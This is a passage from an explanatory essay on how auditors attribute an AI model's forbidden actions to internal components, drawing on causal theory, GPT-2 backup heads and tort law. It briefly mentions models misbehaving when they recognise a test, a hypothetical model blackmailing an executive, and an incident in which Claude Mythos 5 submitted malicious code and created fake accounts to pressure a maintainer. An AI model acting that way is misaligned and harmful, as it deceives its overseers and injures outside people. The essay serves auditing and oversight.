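Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, show why freezing helps. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and refused her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But she never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

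In the backup case, the failed credit check corresponds to h₂. If we remove h₁ and let the model run, h₂ contributes 1.05. If we remove h₁ but freeze h₂ at its actual value of 0, then S = 0 and the action stops. The table shows the results of both tests for all three cases. The only change considered is removal, which sets a contribution to 0.

| | Duplicates | Backup | Many small causes |
|---|---|---|---|
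| Contributions in the original run | 1.2 and 1.1 | 1.1 and 0 | Twenty of 0.075 |
| Score after removing one component | 1.1 or 1.2 | 1.05 without h₁, 1.1 without h₂ | 1.425 |
| But-for causes | None | None | None |
| NESS causes | h₁ and h₂, each separately | h₁ | All twenty, each separately |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl causes | h₁ and h₂ together | h₁, with h₂ frozen at 0 | Any seven together |

The NESS test picks out single components as causes, while the Halpern-Pearl test sometimes picks out groups. In each of these cases, however, a component is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some Halpern-Pearl cause. *AUDITA* proves that this always holds in monotone models, where adding or increasing a contribution never prevents the outcome. It holds because a Halpern-Pearl cause has to break every sufficient set. Any seven of the twenty components include at least one member of every sufficient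 set of fourteen, so removing seven breaks them all.

Freezing makes no difference in a monotone model. Removing one component can only lower the others, so freezing them can only keep the score up. The duplicates and the twenty small components are monotone, but the backup case isn't, because removing h₁ raises h₂. The tests happen to agree there too, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Before looking for causes, *AUDITA* discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which keeps its models monotone. Inside a running network, the auditor can get a similar result by freezing the backup.

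The results of both tests depend on how the auditor divides the model into components. Suppose one head contributes 1.2 and a separate neuron contributes 0.1. The head is sufficient by itself, and the neuron isn't a necessary part of any sufficient set, so the neuron isn't a cause on either test. If the auditor instead treats the head as twelve parts of 0.1 each, there are thirteen equal contributions, any ten of which are sufficient. The neuron is then a cause on both tests, although the model hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that courts are inconsistent about small causes that act beside a big one. Auditors will also be inconsistent unless they state what they counted as one component.

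Experts haven't agreed on a definition of "actual cause" either. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combines NESS with a requirement that the cause make a difference, and had to weaken an earlier version of that requirement because it gave problematic results for preemption. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a principle that any such theory should respect. An auditor who reports that a component was an "actual cause" should therefore also state what they removed and what they froze.

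### What single removals miss

Most causal experiments on language models remove or patch one component at a time. Mueller argues that such experiments systematically miss redundant causes.

In the toy example with duplicates, removing h₁ lowers the score from 2.3 to 1.1, which is some sign that h₁ contributes even though the action continues. Mueller describes a case where even this sign almost disappears. Two neurons both feed a third, and each can drive it almost to its maximum, so the third neuron is only slightly more active with both than with one. Removing either one alone then has a tiny effect on everything downstream, and a researcher who keeps only components with large effects will discard both.

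Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter, even when there are many components to search, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The missed causes would then not be a random sample, and a researcher's account of the model could leave out particular kinds of feature.

Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that a large language model contained simultaneous duplicates in the strict sense, though backups were already known. When several components push the same way, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect. Auditors should therefore record the change in the score as well as whether the action occurred.

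Mueller's main remedy is to inject activations as well as remove them. If the auditor inserts either h₁'s 1.2 or h₂'s 1.1 into a harmless run in which neither duplicate is active, the action appears, which shows that each can produce it. This doesn't work for the twenty small components, because inserting one adds only 0.075.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Researchers found three attention heads that contribute much of the model's prediction of "Mary", and eight others that compensate when those three are removed.

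Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name to the wrong one in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The normal margin was 2.57. Removing all three primary heads lowered it only to 2.29, which makes them look almost unimportant. But with those heads removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primaries and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

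Mueller had expected single removals to find the primary component and miss the backup. These results show that single removals can also badly underestimate the primary component.

The researchers then removed the primary heads again, but froze the eight backups at their outputs from the original run. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This procedure applies the Halpern-Pearl test, with the primary heads as X and the backups as W. Freezing W prevents a response that never occurred in the original run. By this measure, the primary heads accounted for about 0.85 of the margin, three times the estimate from simple removal.

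Strictly, though, the experiment doesn't meet the definition for the outcome "the model prefers Mary". Even with the backups frozen, the model still preferred the right name by an average margin of about 1.7. The experiment does show a larger contribution to the margin, and an auditor should report that instead. Freezing also puts the model into an unusual state, with the primaries missing and the backups behaving as if they were present.

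The eight backups in this experiment were already known, but an auditor will usually have to find them. Gong and colleagues prove that ordinary measurements on the intact model can be insufficient to do so. Suppose the toy model also has a component h₃ that never does anything. While h₁ is active, h₂ and h₃ both contribute 0 and removing either changes nothing, so the two differ only when h₁ is gone.

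Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

growth = (effect of removing it with the primaries gone) − (effect of removing it with the primaries present)

The researchers ranked the other 141 heads by growth. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the result wasn't a general reaction to damage, they removed other groups of three heads, which did similar damage. The ranking then did no better than chance at finding the backups.

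Freezing the eight top-ranked heads, instead of the known backups, lowered the margin by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though this varied a lot between sets of prompts. The evidence that the method finds heads that compensate is therefore good for this task. In eleven of twelve further tests with other groups of heads, the ranking agreed with measured compensation, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the evidence there is weaker.

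### Backups or counterweights?

At about the same time, Ahmad and colleagues offered a different explanation of why models seem to repair themselves. They argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on comes from a component that was already opposing the removed signal in the normal run and opposes it less when the signal shrinks.

Suppose h₁ = 1.5 and a second component r always contributes −0.2 times h₁'s contribution. In the original run r = −0.3, so S = 1.2 and the model acts. Removing h₁ also takes r to 0, so the score falls by 1.2 rather than 1.5. The 0.3 difference arises because r stops lowering the score. It looks like compensation, but r is not a backup, since removing r alone from the original run would have raised the score to 1.5.

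To distinguish the two, the researchers varied the strength of the signal gradually. A backup that switches on should stay quiet until the signal falls far enough and then jump, while a counterweight should change in proportion. In their true-or-false task, they identified one or two neurons in each of four models that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then measured how 81 other directions responded as they weakened and reversed that signal. The roughly linear response mentioned in the previous section held for 68 of them:

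contribution = baseline + γλ

λ is again the dose, with 1 for the original run and −1 for a complete swap. When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and 52 of the 68 were. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. When the signal was weak enough or reversed, some counterweights went beyond letting go and began to support the original verdict.

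They also tested the name task in GPT-2, where their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of the ten followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that many components respond gradually and were already active before anyone removed anything. It is less clear that this explains self-repair in general, because three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit and the main experiments cover only the true-or-false task. The two groups also measured different things. Gong and colleagues tracked the backups' direct contribution to the answer, while Ahmad and colleagues measured each component's total effect. The backups' direct contribution of 0.57 in the normal run does at least show that they were not completely inactive, despite the name "backup".

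The auditor may not need to settle whether r is a backup or a counterweight to decide whether h₁ caused the action. Freezing r at −0.3 while removing h₁ restores the full drop of 1.5, just as freezing a backup does. The distinction matters much more for what the auditor writes about r. A developer who hears that r is a backup for a forbidden action might delete it, which would make the action more likely if r is really a counterweight.

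### The cost of testing components together

An auditor can look for duplicates and backups by removing components in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks, or 156 components. These form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. To be sure of finding a structure like the twenty small causes, the auditor would have to try groups of seven, of which there are about 389 billion. At a thousand reruns per second, this would take about twelve years for a single prompt.

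Exact searches for Halpern-Pearl causes have the same problem. In the tests for *AUDITA*, a search took about 1 second with 8 candidates, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added candidate. If this continued, a search with 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

Auditors can use shortcuts if they already suspect a particular component. Once Gong and colleagues had the three primary heads, they needed only two measurements for each of the 141 candidates, plus two shared ones. This finds backups for a known component but doesn't help find that component, and in a case of pure duplicates there may be nothing to start from. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds a group by adding whichever component helps most at each step, but this also needs a visible effect to guide it.

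Removing a larger group of components is also more likely to stop the action just by breaking the model, so comparing the result with removing random groups of the same size matters even more than it does for single components.

The Halpern-Pearl definition also requires only that freezing some set of components reveal the dependence, so an auditor who tries thousands of sets might find one that does so by chance. Urbaniak and colleagues average over many sets instead of relying on one, with weights that the analyst chooses. A simpler safeguard is for auditors to say in advance which components they will freeze and why.

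### What a null result shows

If the model still takes the action after an auditor removes one component, that component was not a but-for cause of the action, for the input and replacement value tested. A developer planning a fix needs to know this, because disabling that component alone would not have prevented the incident.

If suppressing a component doesn't change the model's behaviour, the component may still have played a part. The same result would come from one of two duplicates, a primary component with a backup, one of many small causes, or a component that does nothing. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the previous section has this weakness. The researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time, and some of them left the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. If several directions carry the model's recognition of a test, suppressing one may leave enough of that recognition in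 the others to maintain the behaviour. The true effect of recognition could therefore be larger than the change measured from any single suppression.

Some further checks take little work. The auditor can look up whether the component pushed towards the action in the original run, and how far the score fell without it. The auditor can also find which other components changed after the removal, then repeat the removal with those components frozen at their original values. If the action now stops, the component was a cause and other components had compensated for its removal. Injecting the component's activation into a harmless run may reveal a duplicate.

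A component that passes all of these checks could still be one of twenty small causes. Removing it would lower the score by only 5%, and neither freezing nor injection would change the action. So if a developer offers a null result as evidence that a feature labelled "deception" was not involved in an incident, the auditor should accept only that removing this feature by itself did not prevent the action.

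## Substantial factor tests and measures of contribution

When no single component was necessary for an action, an auditor may still want to say that one component contributed a great deal. American lawyers have used a similar rule, the substantial factor test, for about a century, and many have come to reject it.

### A test with two jobs

The phrase "substantial factor" comes from a 1912 article by the law professor Jeremiah Smith. As Weigand (2019) explains in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, Smith was content with the but-for test for factual cause but wanted a better rule of proximate cause than foreseeability. He proposed that the defendant's wrong must have been a substantial factor in the damage, by which he meant a considerable one.

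The American Law Institute used the phrase "substantial factor" in its first two Restatements, published in 1934 and 1965. The test let courts hold someone liable for one of two fires that were each enough to destroy a house, and excuse people whose conduct was a but-for cause but a trivial one. Outside cases like the two fires, conduct still had to be a but-for cause to count as substantial.

The drafters explained that a factor is substantial if its effect is large enough "to lead reasonable men to regard it as a cause." A jury deciding whether something was a cause therefore has to decide whether reasonable people would regard it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the test "admittedly circular and vague" and says it handles the two fires only by letting judges follow their intuitions. Commentators also disagree about what the test required. According to the encyclopedia,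 the Restatements treat every but-for cause as substantial, whereas Weigand thinks they required something more.

### *Burrage*: a death with several drugs

In April 2010 Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, smoked marijuana, injected oxycodone, and bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage. He injected heroin several times that day and night, and his wife found him dead the next morning. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years for selling heroin if death "results from" its use. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court had to decide what "results from" meant.

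Two experts testified at the trial. A toxicologist found traces of heroin, codeine, oxycodone and two sedatives in Banka's body. Only morphine, which the body makes from heroin, was above the normal therapeutic range. The toxicologist concluded that the heroin had contributed to the death by interacting with the other drugs to stop Banka's breathing. A medical examiner gave the cause of death as mixed drug intoxication and thought Banka would have been much less likely to die without the heroin. But neither could say that he would have lived without the heroin or that the heroin alone would have killed him.

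Burrage's lawyers asked the judge to tell the jurors that they could convict only if the death would not have occurred without the heroin. The judge refused and told them that the heroin need only have been "a contributing cause." The jury convicted Burrage, the judge sentenced him to 20 years, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily means but-for cause. If a baseball team's first batter hits a home run, everyone would agree that a 1–0 win resulted from it, but nobody would say the same of a 5–2 win. A but-for cause can still be small, such as a dose of poison that kills a man already weakened by several diseases.

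The government argued that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug, so the but-for test would let too many dealers escape the longer sentence. It wanted the law to cover any drug that contributed to a fatal combination. The Court replied that, taken literally, this would include every contribution, however small. The government's lawyer said the test would exclude causes that were "not important enough" but could not say how important a cause had to be. Scalia asked whether making death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%, and answered, "Who knows." He thought this uncertainty was incompatible with proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

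The ruling is fairly narrow. It leaves open what happens when a drug would have been fatal by itself, and Burrage could still receive the ordinary sentence for selling heroin. Scalia also noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. A regulator drafting an audit rule could use those words, but would then have to answer the question that the government's lawyer could not.

### *Doull*: Massachusetts gives up the test

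In spring 2011 Laura Doull went to a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times with shortness of breath. Foster attributed it to Doull's asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs. She died in 2015, aged 43, of complications from a rare disease that such clots can cause. The jury found that Foster had negligently missed the clots but that this had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old, so an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference.

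In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the family argued on appeal that the judge should have asked the jury about a "substantial contributing factor", because the case involved several possible causes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected the argument and dropped the test for most negligence cases. It followed the third Restatement, whose drafters had abandoned the test because they thought that it confused people and that courts had misused it.

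The judges thought the test could lead jurors to excuse or blame people wrongly. The state's model instructions required a substantial factor to be "a material and important ingredient" in causing the harm, so jurors might excuse someone whose small mistake was necessary for it. They might also find the negligence so serious that they never asked whether it made any difference.

Weigand quotes another scholar who called the test "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand represented the defendants in *Doull* and so is not a neutral critic, but the court reached much the same conclusion.

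### The case for keeping it

Justice Lowy agreed with the result in *Doull* but defended the substantial factor test in a separate opinion, which one colleague joined. Lowy thought the but-for question leads jurors to speculate about what might have happened, while the substantial factor test keeps their attention on what did happen. Speculation also helps defendants, who can blame somebody who is not on trial. Massachusetts judges had used the test for decades, and Lowy saw little sign in their cases of the confusion that the Restatement's drafters described.

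This worry matters less in an audit because the auditor can often test what would have happened. Lowy also conceded that, apart from rare cases like the two fires, a factor can hardly be substantial if the harm would have happened without it. If so, the substantial factor test differs from the but-for test mainly in how it directs a jury's attention.

The Massachusetts court counted more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions as requiring but-for cause in most cases as of 2021. Lowy cited Hawaii as a state that had recently reaffirmed the substantial factor test for negligence. *Burrage* lists courts in Washington, California, Michigan and Massachusetts that had accepted a substantial or contributing factor in criminal cases.

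Massachusetts also kept the test for asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to tell which company's product caused the disease. As Sanders explains in *The insubstantiality of the "substantial factor" test for causation*, exposure to one company's asbestos may have done nothing, helped make up a sufficient dose, added to a dose that was already more than sufficient, caused the disease alone, or made it slightly worse. Many courts let a claim proceed only if the worker was exposed to the product regularly, over a long period and at close range. Sanders would rather acknowledge the lack of proof than obscure it with the word "substantial".

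An auditor might adapt this rule by looking for a feature that was active often, strongly and close to the output, but finding one would be evidence only of exposure.

### Recovery scores

Interpretability researchers can put a number on a contribution, which the experts in *Burrage* could not. For activation patching, they often use two similar inputs, a "clean" one on which the model shows the behaviour and a "corrupted" one on which it doesn't. They then measure how far one component's activation from the clean run restores the clean score in the corrupted run:

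recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −1 and the patched score is 1, recovery is 2/4, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, 1 means it fully restored the clean score, and a negative value means it moved the score away from the clean score. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this formula to a model's judgment of whether it has become "safer" or "riskier", using the log-probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier" as the score.

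A patch that recovers half the score can recover a different share of the behaviour under another measure. Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the score is the difference between their log-probabilities. Scores of −1, 1 and 3 then correspond to probabilities of 27%, 73% and 95% for the first answer, so recovery measured in probabilities is 0.68 instead of 0.5. If the auditor records only which answer is more likely, recovery is 1, because the patch changes the answer.

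*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the model's raw scores, because most effects add up on that scale. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and a count of correct answers misses large effects that don't change whether an answer is correct.

### Shares that don't add up

The recoveries of all the components need not add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.5 is not necessarily half the credit. Suppose components h₁ and h₂ are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows three ways a model could combine them, all with a clean score of 3 and a corrupted score of −1. "Removing" a component here means copying its corrupted value into the clean run.

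| | Effects add up | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 + 2h₁ + 2h₂ | −1 + 4h₁h₂ | −1 + 4 × the larger of h₁ and h₂ |
| Recovery from restoring h₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Share lost by removing h₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recoveries of h₁ and h₂, added | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Losses of h₁ and h₂, added | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, so an auditor who only restores components will miss those that work only in combination with others. Removing a component tests whether it is necessary, so an auditor who only removes components will miss those with a backup that does the same job. When two components produce an effect only together, there is no correct way to divide the effect between them, just as there is no correct way to divide responsibility for a death between two drugs that are harmless separately and fatal together.

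Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two results are related:

loss from removing = gain from restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the table, it is 0 when the effects are additive, 4 when both components are needed, and −4 when either one alone is enough.

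The interaction tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both methods. On a grammar task whose inputs differed in one word, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). The correlation fell to 0.51 on a task that involved completing a sentence with the right name, where the inputs were altered more heavily. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15, so the choice of method could largely determine which heads an auditor called important.

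*Introspecting Alignment Shifts* reports the average of the results from patching in both directions. Averaging gives one convenient number but hides the interaction. In the table, the average for h₁ is 0.5 in all three columns, although the three models work quite differently.

A group of components can even have a share above 100%. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the name task, the score fell by 3.68. When they removed only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task, it fell by about 4.7. The circuit's share of the heads' effect was more than 125% because removing the other 118 heads as well raised the score again.

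### Attribution graphs

A recovery score describes one component's effect on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to show how features affect one another along the way. They trained a tool called a transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using features that people can label. For a given prompt, the active features become the nodes of the graph, and weighted arrows called edges connect them:

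edge weight = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

If the source's activation is 2 and the connection strength is 0.3, the edge weight is 0.6. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this input is above a threshold. The weights add up because the researchers freeze a rescaling step and the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

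The researchers gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, edges run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and then to a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by changing the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph. If they are right, an auditor would be wrong to infer a small contribution from a small weight.

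Transcoders also make errors, which the researchers correct by adding "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder missed. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on the prompt for which the researchers built it. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. Without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' best version of an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They also prune their graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

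Later work often reports two scores, completeness and replacement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes completeness as the share of the input to a graph's nodes that comes from features instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node. It is usually lower because a single error node rules out the whole path. If features supplied 90% of the input at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence would avoid errors.

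In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs had a completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, so nearly 40% of the influence passed through something nobody could interpret. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for two small models. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), an uncorrected replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original's top token 98.7% of the time, far above 50%, although the test prompts were different.

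Even a perfect match in outputs wouldn't show that the replacement model produced them in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a less encouraging result from a related method, where the circuits small enough for researchers to interpret preserved only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task (a faithfulness score of 0.21).

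### Why links don't multiply into a cause

An auditor can easily follow the edges of an attribution graph from a suspicious feature to the output and wrongly conclude that the feature caused the action. The earlier example of the hiker who ducks a boulder illustrates this error.

Suppose the boulder raises ducking by 1, ducking raises the chance of survival by 1 unit, and the boulder directly lowers the chance of survival by 1 unit. Multiplying along the path through ducking gives the boulder an effect of +1, but its total effect is 0. A complete linear graph would include the boulder's direct effect, so adding up every path would give the correct total. An auditor will get the total wrong if they follow only one path, or if their graph lacks the other path because somebody pruned it or because it runs through attention.

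Thresholds cause a separate problem, because a feature can contribute to a but-for cause of an action without affecting whether the model acts. Suppose feature A contributes 0.4 to feature B, other features contribute 0.6, and the model acts whenever B is at least 0.5. Removing B stops the action, so B is a but-for cause. Removing A lowers B from 1 to 0.6, so the model still acts.

Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. An exception is a bottleneck that all of A's influence must pass through and that A can fully control. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among single neurons, heads or features. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is one, but it contains too much to interpret.

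### Could a number replace "substantial"?

A regulator could try to answer Scalia's question by ruling that a component counts as a cause if its recovery score is at least 0.3, but the precision would be misleading. The same component can score 0 or 1 depending on whether the auditor restores or removes it, and 0.5 or 0.68 depending on the scale. The rule would also exclude all twenty small causes in the previous section, although together they produce the whole effect. Mueller notes that researchers already use such arbitrary cut-offs to turn a range of effects into a list of causes.

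In cases about toxic substances, courts generally let a jury decide whether the substance caused a particular person's illness if the disease is more than twice as common among exposed people as among others. This threshold comes from the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Above twice the rate, more than half of the cases in the exposed group would not have occurred without the exposure. The threshold leaves the but-for test unchanged. Despite this reasoning, the American Law Institute warns courts against turning scientific criteria into rigid legal rules. A recovery score of 0.3 has no justification comparable to the one for the courts' threshold.

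A number is more useful when it measures the outcome the regulator cares about. Suppose an auditor reports that removing a component cut the rate of a forbidden action from 20% of runs to 4%, while removing random components of similar size cut it to only 19%. Readers can judge how important that result is without the word "substantial". A regulator could also decide how large a reduction obliges a developer to investigate, as long as the rule fixes the inputs and the replacement value in advance. That would be a policy choice about which causes matter, much like the one Smith had in mind in 1912.

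## What a mechanism can do and what it did on one occasion

If removing a component cuts a forbidden action from 20% of runs to 4%, an auditor has learned how the component affects the model's behaviour across many runs. To explain an incident, the auditor also has to establish whether the component caused the action in that particular run. Courts face the same problem in cases about toxic substances, where a study can show that a chemical causes a disease without showing which people got the disease from it.

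### General and specific causation

The American Law Institute draws this distinction in a comment on section 28 of its Restatement, reproduced in OpenCasebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*. General causation means that a substance can cause a given disease, and specific causation means that exposure to the substance caused a particular person's disease.

The distinction rarely matters in accidents. When a passenger breaks a leg in a car crash, everyone knows that crashes can break legs, and usually nothing else could have broken this one. But many diseases have several causes, some unknown, so researchers compare how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed groups. The comparison doesn't show which exposed patients would have stayed healthy without the exposure.

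A claimant must also prove that the exposure took place. The Restatement treats exposure, general causation and specific causation as ways of organising the evidence, and the claimant must still prove but-for cause. If a disease has only one known cause, proof of exposure is nearly enough to establish what caused a particular case.

Auditors make both general and specific causal claims. "Suppressing this feature lowers the rate of blackmail" is general, and "this feature made the model blackmail the executive in run 212" is specific. Whether the feature was active in run 212 is the counterpart of exposure, and an auditor can read it from the activations. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model mostly needs general findings, while someone explaining an incident to the people it harmed needs a specific one.

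### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests, as shown in the table. A "forward pass" is one trip through the network from input to output.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
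|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new tricks for getting round refusal |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? | For this forward pass, the change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other inputs |

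A general audit finding, about what a mechanism can do, needs evidence from interventions. A specific finding, about what the mechanism did on one occasion, is a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened in that run under different conditions.

Researchers often word their results more strongly than their methods allow. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claims of a higher level than the evidence supported. They relied partly on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguity more than error. The test-recognition score for Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema criticised has a similar problem, because the judge answers a counterfactual question from readings of the activations.

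### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The difficulty is familiar in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug.

A model seems to avoid this difficulty. Answering a counterfactual question means keeping the background conditions as they were, changing one thing and working out the result. A doctor has to guess at most of those conditions, but a developer can save everything that determines a forward pass, including the random draw that selects the next token.

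Suppose a model gives "comply" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model complies if the number is below 0.6. Weakening some feature lowers the probability of complying to 0.45. If the model complied and the log contains the draw, the auditor can tell whether the feature made the difference. With a draw of 0.5, the model would have refused had the feature been weaker, but with a draw of 0.3 it would have complied anyway. If nobody saved the draw, the auditor knows only that it was below 0.6. Weakening the feature would have changed the outcome only for draws between 0.45 and 0.6, so the chance that the feature made the difference is 0.15/0.6, or 25%.

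An auditor can therefore check the counterfactual for a single forward pass. This fits the refusal example, where Joshi and colleagues accept a claim about one pass, and "largely unverifiable" seems too strong for claims that narrow. Their doubts are more persuasive about wider claims. They point out that anyone who says a component was necessary must state what stays fixed when it is removed. An auditor can freeze the backup components or let them respond. Rerunning the model gives an exact answer in either case, but it doesn't show which version the finding should use. Joshi and colleagues also say it is still a research question when patching an activation in a transformer gives a proper counterfactual answer.

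Exact reruns also take some engineering. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests a server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model outputs and everything it writes afterwards. An auditor should first rerun the unaltered model and confirm that it reproduces the log. If it doesn't, a different result after an intervention may not be due to the intervention.

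### From a rate to one incident

Often an auditor can't rerun the incident and has only rates. Suppose that suppressing a component cuts a forbidden behaviour from 8% of runs to 3%. In 1,000 runs, that is a fall from 80 cases to 30, and the share of cases attributed to the component is

(80 − 30) / 80 = 62.5%

Suppose the same 1,000 runs are repeated with the same inputs and random draws but with the component suppressed, and only 30 show the behaviour. Then the component was a but-for cause in at least 50 of the original 80 cases, or 62.5%. The true share is higher if suppression also provokes the behaviour in a few runs that were previously clean, because fewer than 30 of the original cases then persist. In some of the remaining cases, the component may also have been one of two duplicates, either of which could produce the behaviour.

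If the auditor knows only that an incident was one of those 80 cases, it is more likely than not that the incident would not have happened without the component. Courts use this reasoning when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease. Here the rate with the component is 2.67 times the rate without it. The chance that the component was not a but-for cause could still be as high as 37.5%.

The inference depends on measuring the two rates reliably. With only 100 runs in each condition, the auditor would see 8 cases in one and 3 in the other. If the component had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in nine. The fall in the rate must also come from the component's own role, not from general damage that makes the model worse at everything.

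Even when the rates are reliable, the incident may differ from the average case. The Restatement considers whether the claimant's dose and personal characteristics were similar to those of the people in the study, and whether the claimant had other exposures. Suppose the component was active in 60 of the 80 cases. Setting it to zero changes nothing in the 20 cases where it was inactive, so those recur, along with 10 of the 60. The overall minimum share is therefore 50/80, or 62.5%. If the component was active in the incident, the minimum rises to 50/60, or 83%, and if it was inactive, the share is zero. An auditor who has the activations but reports only the overall figure ignores the most useful evidence available.

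Other evidence can also strengthen a weaker result. If suppression cuts the rate only from 8% to 5%, or from 80 cases to 50 in 1,000 runs, the attributed share is 30/80, or 37.5%. But suppose that 30 of the 50 surviving cases came from ambiguous instructions and the instructions in the incident were clear. Excluding those 30 cases from the original 80 raises the attributed share to 30/50, or 60%. This is why the drafters, in the comment that OpenCasebook reproduces, consider it usually inappropriate for courts to require a doubling of risk. Depending on the other evidence in a case, a smaller increase may be enough or a larger one may not be.

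The drafters also mention evidence that comes closer to an experiment on the individual. A patient's reaction may stop when doctors withdraw a substance and return when they give it again. Courts have occasionally accepted this, along with other evidence, without separate proof that the substance can cause the disease. An auditor can do something similar by restarting a logged run many times from a point shortly before the forbidden action, with and without the suspected cause.

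### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried this on a real incident. On 28 July 2026 its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had been testing models on cybersecurity challenges with internet access deliberately switched on. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

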